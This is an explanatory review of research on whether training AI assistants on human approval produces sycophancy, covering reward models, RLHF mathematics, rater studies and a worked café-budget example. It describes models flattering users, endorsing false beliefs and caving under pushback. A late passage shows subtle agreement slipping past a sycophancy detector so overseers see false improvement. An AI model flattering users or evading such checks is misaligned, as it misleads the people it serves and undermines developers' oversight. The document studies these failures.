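# Does optimizing AI to be likable and engaging conflict with honesty and oversight?

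## How AI assistants are trained on human approval

Large language models power AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, as well as companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Companies shape these models partly by asking people which answers they like. This method helped turn raw text predictors into usable products, but people sometimes like an answer because it pleases them, whether or not it is right. Researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy, in which a model agrees with, praises or validates a user who needed a correction or a qualification. Human approval enters at many stages between the first training run and the sale of a subscription. At each stage, trying to make a model likable could make it less honest or make it harder for developers to see when it is wrong.

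A user wants to open a café. She has saved €30,000 and will sign a five-year lease on Friday. She gives an AI assistant her budget and asks what it thinks. The budget assumes sixty customers a day spending €4 each, thirty days a month, against €9,000 in monthly rent and wages. One possible answer praises the location and her courage, calls the budget refreshingly concrete and offers to brainstorm names. Another compliments the care she has taken, but points out that her own figures bring in €7,200 a month, so the café would lose €1,800 before buying any coffee, and advises her to hold off on the lease. Many people would be grateful for the second answer after a few days, but she rates the answer that evening, when she may still prefer the first.

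### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It predicts the next token (a chunk of text) from the tokens so far, and repeats this step to produce a whole passage, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training from human feedback. In pretraining, developers adjust the model over a vast body of text until it predicts well. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is not yet an assistant. Given the café message, it might produce the next post in a forum thread.

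The template for the rest comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how researchers turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers then trained the model to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

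Writing good answers is slow, and people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one, so the contractors next became raters. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Records of which answer a rater preferred are called preference data. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown. If both café answers had missed the shortfall, the rater would still have picked one, and the pick would have counted as a preference.

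Raters cannot score the enormous number of answers that a training run produces, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The link between numbers and choices is usually a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

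Suppose the reward model gives the pleasing café answer a score of 2 and the correcting one a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 out of 100 raters would choose the pleasing answer. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

Training penalizes the reward model more when it gave a lower probability to the answer the rater chose. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is that probability. If the model gives the pleasing answer a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks that answer and 1.31 when the rater picks the correcting one. Over many comparisons, training adjusts the scores until the predicted odds roughly match the raters' real ones. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true. If 73 of 100 raters had chosen the correction, the same procedure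 would have rewarded candor exactly as much as it now rewards pleasing answers.

Then comes the step that gives the whole method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all: by this point the reward model stands in for the raters. Since it is only an imitation of them, developers also penalize the assistant for drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

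$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the assistant in training and π_base the model it started from. KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The number β sets the optimization pressure, that is, how strongly training pushes toward high scores. With a small β the assistant stays close to its starting point, and with a large one it chases reward. Developers can apply the same kind of pressure without any further training, by drawing N answers, scoring them all and showing the user only the winner. A larger N means more pressure.

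The instructions raters receive matter as much as the mathematics. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, but in the final evaluations they asked their contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". *Lecture 8* of the same course points out that a reward model has to compress helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into a single score, so the score doesn't show which quality earned it.

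*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how training moved from a single pipeline in 2022 to open recipes that, by 2024, added rewards a computer can verify. Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks followed in 2025, and in 2026 many specialist models were merged back into one. Flattery doesn't raise the score when a program runs code against tests, so human approval now matters less on tasks of that sort, but no test can settle a question like whether someone should sign a lease. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models' preference data is not public. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a rare look at one company's reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's rules, and also "do users like them". The relative weights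 of these signals shape the resulting model.

### Where else approval gets in

Any human reaction that developers use to train or select models is an approval signal, and paid raters supply only some of them.

The most familiar form of feedback is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window. Some companies use the clicks only to compare models, while others train on them, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days. Users who click these buttons rate answers to their own prompts, whereas InstructGPT's contractors rated answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what those people wanted. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, about whether the person who writes a prompt should rate the answers at all, given the risk of sycophancy. However, a live conversation cannot easily continue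 if a stranger has to choose each reply.

Before a release, companies run A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new model and the developers compare their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Public leaderboards also compare models by user preference. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie.

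Retention, the share of users who come back after a week or a month, is the loosest of these signals because nobody has judged a particular answer. People return to a product because it solves their problems, out of habit, or because they are lonely. OpenAI addresses the temptation to optimize for retention in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it commits to optimizing responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The company still has to decide which time on site is beneficial.

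### Manner, warmth, agreement, engagement

Discussions of "likable" AI tend to run together four things that can vary separately.

A model's likability is how pleasant people rate it to be. A pleasant manner is clear, polite and easy to deal with. Warmth is narrower and means a friendly, caring, empathetic manner. A crisp, courteous reference librarian can be very likable without being especially warm.

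Agreement concerns the content of a reply, not its tone. An assistant that endorses a user's café plan agrees with her whether its reply is effusive or curt. Agreement is appropriate when the user is right and becomes sycophancy when she needed correcting. It is called social sycophancy when it concerns her conduct, feelings or self-image rather than a factual claim. For example, telling her that the budget adds up when it doesn't is ordinary sycophancy, while telling her that she was right to stop speaking to the brother who doubted it may well be social sycophancy.

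Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, measured in messages, session length or return visits. It can rise without any of the other three rising. A user who spends an hour arguing with an assistant counts as far more engaged than one who gets the right answer after a single message and leaves.

In their own rules, developers distinguish warmth from agreement. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, an assistant may empathize with why a user holds a view but should not change its own stance just to agree. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that saying something hard to hear, without harshness, is "a way of exemplifying care for the person". The café answer that corrects the user, for example, is kind and also does the sum. An answer can surely be warm without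 agreeing, but whether training can separate the two is still open. If the answers that raters prefer tend to be both warm and agreeable, a reward model that learns from a single score may end up rewarding both.

### What honesty and oversight require

The pleasing café answer is not honest, even though every sentence in it could be true, and a definition of honesty has to explain why. The location may be lovely, and the budget is concrete.

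The two companies' rulebooks largely agree on honesty. OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission, and it rules out white lies. In one of its examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks if she will ever forgive him, and the model must not reply that she surely will if he is truly sorry. Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is more detailed. It says the model should assert only what it believes, convey exactly as much confidence as it has, volunteer what the user would want to know, and avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading implication. It also rules out being deliberately vague to placate someone. But Anthropic wants honesty to work almost as an absolute rule, whereas OpenAI treats it as a default that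 explicit instructions can override.

Neither company requires a model to volunteer everything it knows. Askell and colleagues describe a weak duty to share information and a strong duty not to deceive. For example, a patient may want to discuss a diagnosis without hearing the odds of survival. When someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks if they could have done anything, the model should not claim that nothing could have helped, but it may say that hindsight makes clear what nobody could see at the time. A workable standard is that an honest assistant states nothing it takes to be false, volunteers bad news that bears on the user's decision, praises work no more than it deserves and shows how sure it is. Both companies concede that their models do not always meet these targets, which are also hard to test. Ouyang and colleagues noted that measuring honesty means comparing a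 model's output with its "belief", which they could not observe, so they measured whether its statements were true instead.

Oversight is the ability of people to notice that a model is wrong or misbehaving and to correct, withhold or withdraw it. An approval signal helps with this only if it differs between good and bad work. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 answers contain a serious flaw, and users give a thumbs-down to 70% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones. Developers who read the 160 disliked answers will find 70 flawed ones, compared with about 16 in a random sample of the same size. If users cannot see the flaws and dislike 10% of all answers, the 100 disliked answers will include 10 flawed ones, no better than a random sample. If the flaws flatter users, who then dislike only 5% of the flawed answers, the 95 disliked answers will include 5 flawed ones, and developers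 would find more by picking answers at random.

Disagreement among raters is a smaller problem than a bias most of them share. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Collecting more votes averages out random differences, but it doesn't remove a shared bias.

### Three claims to test

The charge that likability conflicts with honesty and oversight combines three claims:

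1. **Liking biases evaluation.** People who find an answer or a model pleasant judge its substance to be better than it is.
2. **Biased evaluation weakens feedback as oversight.** Ratings then differ less between good and bad work, and developers lose a warning they had relied on.
3. **Selection favors charm over trustworthiness.** Training, release decisions and customers' choices, taken together, promote the more charming model over the more reliable one.

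The worry that training on human approval produces flattery rests on several assumptions, each of which could be wrong on its own. Raters may prefer being corrected to being flattered, at least on facts they can check. If they do lean toward flattery, developers can still use expert reviewers, automatic tests and evaluations built to catch sycophancy, and a company that uses them may lose little if its users are easily taken in. Flattery can also drive customers away. An owner whose café closed after an assistant praised the plan for it may pay for a different assistant next time.

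## Whether human raters prefer agreement to correction

The standard explanation for sycophancy is that models learn it from raters who prefer agreement. Much of the evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which examined first what raters had rewarded in the past, and then how they choose between a pleasing falsehood and a correction.

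For the first part they used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic that records which of two answers crowdworkers found more helpful. They sampled 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or more assertive, and which agreed better with the beliefs that the user had stated or implied. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

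$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φ_i is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, while α_i is the weight that best fits the choices. The formula has the same form as a reward model's, but a person can understand its features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

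Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an assertive tone predicted better in some versions of the analysis. But no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so if two answers were otherwise alike, raters would prefer the more agreeable one at most about 56% of the time. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

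Sharma and colleagues built cases in which agreement and truth conflict, because an average over ordinary conversations doesn't show what raters do then. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that eating carrots improves night vision, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. Each came with a bare correction ("I don't think that's right"), a correction that explained the error, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the false belief. The sycophantic answers were unusually good because the researchers instructed a model to deceive subtly, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

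The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, but the sycophantic answer was a polished paragraph and the correction was a single sentence. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, though on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers per misconception compared the sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were not the users who supposedly held the false belief. The experiment therefore measures whether third parties can tell a good argument for a true claim from a good argument for a false one. It does not show whether people who hold a misconception would rather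 have it confirmed or corrected.

### Feelings, conduct and tone

Many people ask assistants for personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the study of sycophancy to such questions, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. GPT-4o, given detailed instructions, checked whether each answer validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance, or accepted a doubtful premise without comment. On open-ended requests for advice, the 11 models tested validated the user in 72% of answers, compared with 22% for humans. They avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21% for humans, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

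In a separate test of whether models side with whoever is talking, Cheng and colleagues took conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they behaved badly, and had each one retold from the other party's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models told each party that they were not in the wrong.

The same team scored four preference datasets and found that the answers raters preferred were more socially sycophantic than the ones they rejected. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) describe the differences as small in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. The differences are far smaller than the 50-point gap in validation between models and people.

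Whether raters prefer sycophancy also depends on the kind. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work, found more validation and more indirect language in preferred answers, but no difference in how often they accepted the user's framing. Accepting a bad premise affects the substance of an answer, while validation and indirect language largely affect its phrasing.

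Raters may therefore be rewarding courtesy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote people's comments on such conflicts to sound more receptive while keeping the same judgment and reasons. Participants preferred the receptive answers even when they did not sympathize with the person asking, so a reader who thinks the asker behaved badly can still prefer an answer that says so kindly.

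### When the user is right

An answer may also agree with the user because the user is right. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with the user's beliefs, whether true or false. They controlled for which answer GPT-4 judged more truthful, but they did not analyze users who were right separately from users who were wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model as a grader, giving it written rules and worked examples. The grader first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Finally, it flags agreement as inappropriate if the answer didn't challenge a claim that called for it. In the café example, "my budget works" is an invalid claim, so an answer that praises the budget scores 6 and is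 flagged. If the budget had added up, the same praise would still score 6 but wouldn't be flagged.

The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 answers, and the agreed verdict of five experts on 93% of another 99. These are good figures, but the people whose verdicts it matched specialize in studying sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize research in this field for not evaluating how people perceive sycophancy. An answer that the grader scores as validation may have seemed merely polite to the original rater.

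The team applied the grader to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena and to Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators in five countries. They kept only conversations in which the user made a claim. For each dataset, they calculated a margin by taking the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracting the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

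In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. Ties, where both answers scored the same on agreeableness, were the most common result in all three datasets, making up 40% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer was preferred about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Two other grading models gave margins in the same direction.

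Unlike the regression, these raw margins do not adjust for other differences between the two answers, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was clearer or more complete. The margins also vary a great deal with the kind of claim, as the following breakdown shows in percentage points.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
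| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7 |

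When a user's factual claim was valid, raters who preferred the agreeable answer were choosing the correct one, and no developer would want to train that preference out. In HH-RLHF, the margin in favor of agreement falls from +14.5 on valid factual claims to +3.4 on invalid moral ones. Some of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in this dataset may therefore come from cases where the user was right.

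Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That is a fair description of Community Alignment, but it fits Chatbot Arena poorly. The largest margin in Chatbot Arena, +23.4, is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid, which might include a tenant's claim that a negligent landlord deserves a flood of fake reviews. Contested moral claims come next, at +19.6, and a good answer to those would usually mention the other side.

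Two facts qualify the Arena result. Preferred answers there were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to be flagged for inappropriate agreement, so many of the winning answers must have been a little less challenging without being inappropriately agreeable. The breakdown also includes any group with more than 100 comparisons, and in a group close to that size, chance alone could shift the margin by ten points or more. The true margin for the same claims in Community Alignment, measured at −2.3, could easily be zero. The 26-point gap between the two datasets is harder to attribute to chance.

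### Whose question it is

Raters had different roles in the three datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users choosing for themselves, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of users. Community Alignment's annotators worked on a project designed to study diverse values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this may have made them more conscious of values when judging answers. Someone who has just described a row with a sister probably reads the two replies differently from an annotator judging what a good reply would be.

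Both the raters and the answers differ. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers being compared usually come from different models, so they may differ in length, layout and knowledge as well as agreeableness. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the 26-point gap is unknown.

Shapira and colleagues single out one candidate, which is whether the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They measure bias on a prompt x by taking pairs made up of one answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it:

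$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right]$$

The average covers all such pairs. B is positive if raters lean toward agreement and negative if they lean toward correction. Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why B might be positive. Raters may favor the answer that seems more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may favor the answer that matches their own belief, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. Self-agreement does harm only when the rater shares the user's mistake, which is always the case when the rater wrote the prompt.

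Suppose that people who hold a certain misconception prefer the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 20% of the time. If the prompts come from people who hold the misconception and they rate the answers themselves, agreement wins 70% of comparisons and B is about +0.85. If strangers rate the answers instead, and one in five of them holds the misconception, agreement wins 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30% of comparisons and B is about −0.85. The reward model would then favor correction, even though the answers and each group's preferences are the same. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on prompt writers' ratings produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than training on strangers' ratings.

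No published study appears to have run the obvious test, which is to show identical pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, and compare their choices. The indirect evidence is mixed. Chatbot Arena's users have the most personal stake in their questions, and they show by far the larger margin on invalid moral claims. As the harm from wrong agreement goes from low to high, the margin rises from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and falls from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. This is roughly what one would expect if people want reassurance most about their own serious problems. But HH-RLHF has the higher margin over all claims, which the conjecture does not explain.

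Other experiments also suggest, but don't establish, that raters favor agreement more when the view being judged is their own. Sharma's crowdworkers, who judged responses to other people's misconceptions, mostly chose the truthful ones. Participants in experiments by Cheng (2025), some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality. But the first study concerned facts and the second concerned personal conflicts, so the difference in subject could explain the results just as well.

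If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up clicks are especially likely to favor agreement, because they come from the people who wrote the prompts. But a supportive tone would still influence ratings from strangers.

### From labels to behavior

All of these audits describe labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the preference data they graded, and a model can learn something different from what its raters meant.

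This could happen if a reward model learns too broad a rule. In a hypothetical dataset, 80 of every 100 claims are valid. Raters favor agreement by 14 points on the valid claims and correction by 6 points on the other 20. Averaged over the whole dataset, they favor agreement by 0.8 × 14 − 0.2 × 6 = 10 points. A reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones would learn to reward agreement everywhere, even on the 20 claims where raters preferred correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and recommend rebalancing the data before training. A clean audit therefore doesn't guarantee an honest model, particularly since optimization can magnify a slight bias.

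Labels can also lean toward sycophancy without training on them changing the model much. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They tested whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pushback, whether it echoed users' opinions, and how it scored on the ELEPHANT measures. In all nine combinations of model and test, the models already showed, after supervised fine-tuning, at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

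Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside the models that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. In all three families, the answers marked as preferred in the training data activated this pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. The labels therefore favored agreement, as the standard explanation predicts, but most of the sycophancy was there before the models were trained on them. The example answers used in fine-tuning activated the pattern about as strongly on average, and the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many of these examples.

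Human approval may still have influenced the models indirectly, because stronger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. The models studied were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the balance could differ in the largest commercial systems.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages of training. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models and measured how far a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" moved the probability of each option. Every model that had only been pretrained already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Pretrained models largely kept their answers when told only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but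 every later version dropped them more often.

The two studies partly disagree about pushback, since Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models often gave in. Their challenges were stronger, escalating from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, and they judged free-form replies instead of the probabilities of lettered options. But Yao and colleagues do not attribute giving in to raters' preferences either. Some of the versions that gave in more often than their pretrained originals had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

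## How training amplifies a small preference for agreement

Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the assistant. If raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, the assistant may give it much more often than that, because training turns raters' choices into scores and then pushes the assistant toward high-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens, how large the effect is and what correction would stop it. Other researchers have studied whether real assistants became sycophantic in this way, and their findings conflict.

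### From scores to behavior

RLHF rewards high scores and charges the assistant for drifting from its starting point, with β setting the balance. The charge for an answer grows with how much more often the assistant now gives it than the starting model did. Training can improve the total by shifting probability toward any answer whose reward, minus its charge, is higher than the others'. Nothing is left to gain once this difference is the same for every answer:

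$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} = \text{constant}$$

Solving for π gives the fully trained assistant:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Z is the average of e^{βr} over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained assistant can give the same answers as before, but it gives them with different frequencies. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's frequency, relative to the others, by e^β. Real training algorithms only approximate this ideal.

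To see what happens to sycophancy, take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let A be 1 for answers that endorse the belief and 0 for answers that correct it. The average of A is then the share of answers that agree. Before training, this share is E[A], taken over the starting model's answers. After training, each answer counts with weight e^{βr}, so the share becomes E[A e^{βr}] / Z. Subtracting one from the other gives the theorem:

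$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if the starting model's agreeing answers have larger weights e^{βr}, on average, than its correcting ones, and negative if they have smaller weights. Training therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the covariance is positive.

Since A is either 0 or 1, the same result has a form that is easier to read:

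$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones. The sign depends only on which average weight is larger. The factor p(1−p) is largest at p = 1/2 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If the starting model almost never endorses a misconception, there are very few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

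When pressure is weak (small β), e^{βr} is close to 1 + βr, so comparing average weights amounts to comparing average rewards. Sycophancy then rises if the agreeing answers score higher on average than the correcting ones. This difference in average scores is the reward tilt, and it equals the rater bias B defined earlier if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

### A worked example

If raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 55% of the time, the reward model fits this with a gap of log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 between the two scores. For simplicity, this example assumes that all agreeing answers have the same score and all correcting answers share a lower one.

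The starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and developers train it with β = 5. Training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by e^{5 × 0.20} = 2.7 relative to correcting ones. Out of 100 answers, the 30 that agree now count as 82, while the 70 that correct the user still count as 70. The trained assistant therefore agrees 82/(82 + 70) = 54% of the time. Raters only slightly favored agreement, but training moved the assistant from usually correcting the user to usually agreeing.

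The outcome depends on the pressure, on the direction of the raters' bias and on the starting model:

| Starting model agrees | Raters choose agreement | After training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 30% | 45% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 1% | 55% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |

If raters slightly prefer correction to agreement, the same training makes the assistant more honest. If the model is already confident in its answer and agrees only 1% of the time, the same pressure raises that rate by less than two points, compared with 24 in the original case. These values of β are illustrative, since the effect of a given β depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary.

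Best-of-N selection, which shows users only the highest-scoring of N answers, can amplify a small gap even faster because it uses only the answers' ranking. In the example, any agreeing answer outranks every correcting one. Four draws from the starting model include at least one agreeing answer 76% of the time, so best-of-4 agrees that often, and would even if the gap were 0.02 instead of 0.20. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap much more than this. Shapira and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for best-of-N that uses an answer's rank in place of its reward.

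### Why average scores can mislead

Agreeing answers vary in how well they score, and strong training favors the best-scoring ones. Suppose nine in ten agree tactfully and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are absurdly effusive and lose 99% of the time. If corrections score 0, tactful answers score +0.41 and effusive ones −4.60. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons with corrections, but their average score is slightly negative, at −0.09.

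At β = 5, training raises the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 75%, as gushing answers nearly disappear and tactful ones gain a weight of 7.6. The flattery that remains is also the kind raters find hardest to object to. A developer going by the average would expect training to reduce sycophancy, and under extremely weak pressure it would.

Shapira and colleagues constructed examples of both problems. In one, agreement wins most comparisons but has the lower average reward. In another, the effect of training changes direction as β grows, because a few corrections with very high scores eventually outweigh everything else. To predict the effect of strong training, developers therefore need the whole distribution of scores, especially the highest ones.

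### A penalty that cancels the effect

The obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The corrected reward is r − λA, and the question is how large λ should be. In the worked example, agreeing answers would then have a relative weight of e^{5(0.20 − λ)}. Agreement stays at 30% if this weight equals 1, which requires λ = 0.20. In general, the penalty is

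$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty is zero if training would have reduced agreement without it. In the case with tactful and gushing answers, the penalty is 0.38, although the average scores suggest that none is needed.

Training with this penalty produces an assistant that agrees no more often than the starting model and is otherwise as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. Developers therefore keep as much as possible of what the raters taught it. However, the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that agreed with 30% of false beliefs before training still agrees with 30% afterward. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derived a single penalty that keeps agreement steady on average across many prompts.

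The method depends on reliably detecting, during training, when a user's belief is false and an answer endorses it. The endorsement can be subtle. An assistant might tell the café owner that many successful places started with a budget like hers, which implies that her budget works without saying so.

In the worked example, suppose half of the agreeing answers are blunt and half are subtle in this way, and the detector catches only the blunt ones. With λ = 0.20, the blunt answers gain nothing, but the subtle ones still multiply by 2.7. Total agreement rises from 30% to 44%, while the share of answers the detector flags falls from 15% to 12%. Developers who watch the detector would therefore believe the assistant had become more honest.

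A detector can also penalize agreement with users who are right, which teaches the assistant to quibble. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to remove the signal for user agreement from inside reward models with a linear correction. Whenever the correction reduced agreement with wrong answers, it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses, because the signal overlapped with useful ones. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who lowered sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

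### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward tilt of real reward models. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or an objection to the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user's stance and 64 after being told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128.

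The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest, so human feedback in this test rewarded honesty more often than flattery. The share of prompts that favored agreement was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and was slightly higher when the user objected than when the user made a suggestion.

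The instructions may have changed more than agreement. An answer written to support the user may also sound warmer or more confident, and a reward model may be responding to those qualities. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or tone. Some of the questions are odd tests of honesty, including one in which the user suggests that the assistant's favorite color is blue.

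*One Bias After Another* reports a similar problem in a different set of reward models. When the user suggested a wrong answer, every model favored it more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time.

To test the theorem's prediction, Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by whether the tilt favored agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N selection to another model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the tilt favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction. They used the same reward model to measure the tilt and select the answers, so this support is weaker than it might appear. The test does show that a tilt measured on answers one model was instructed to write predicts the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers. That second model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

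### Whether RLHF is the source

The theorem takes the starting model as given, so it can't show how much of an assistant's sycophancy was there before RLHF. Yang and colleagues found that most of it was in the models they studied. Yao and colleagues, who studied 13 versions of open models from five families, also measured how firmly each version held to its answers.

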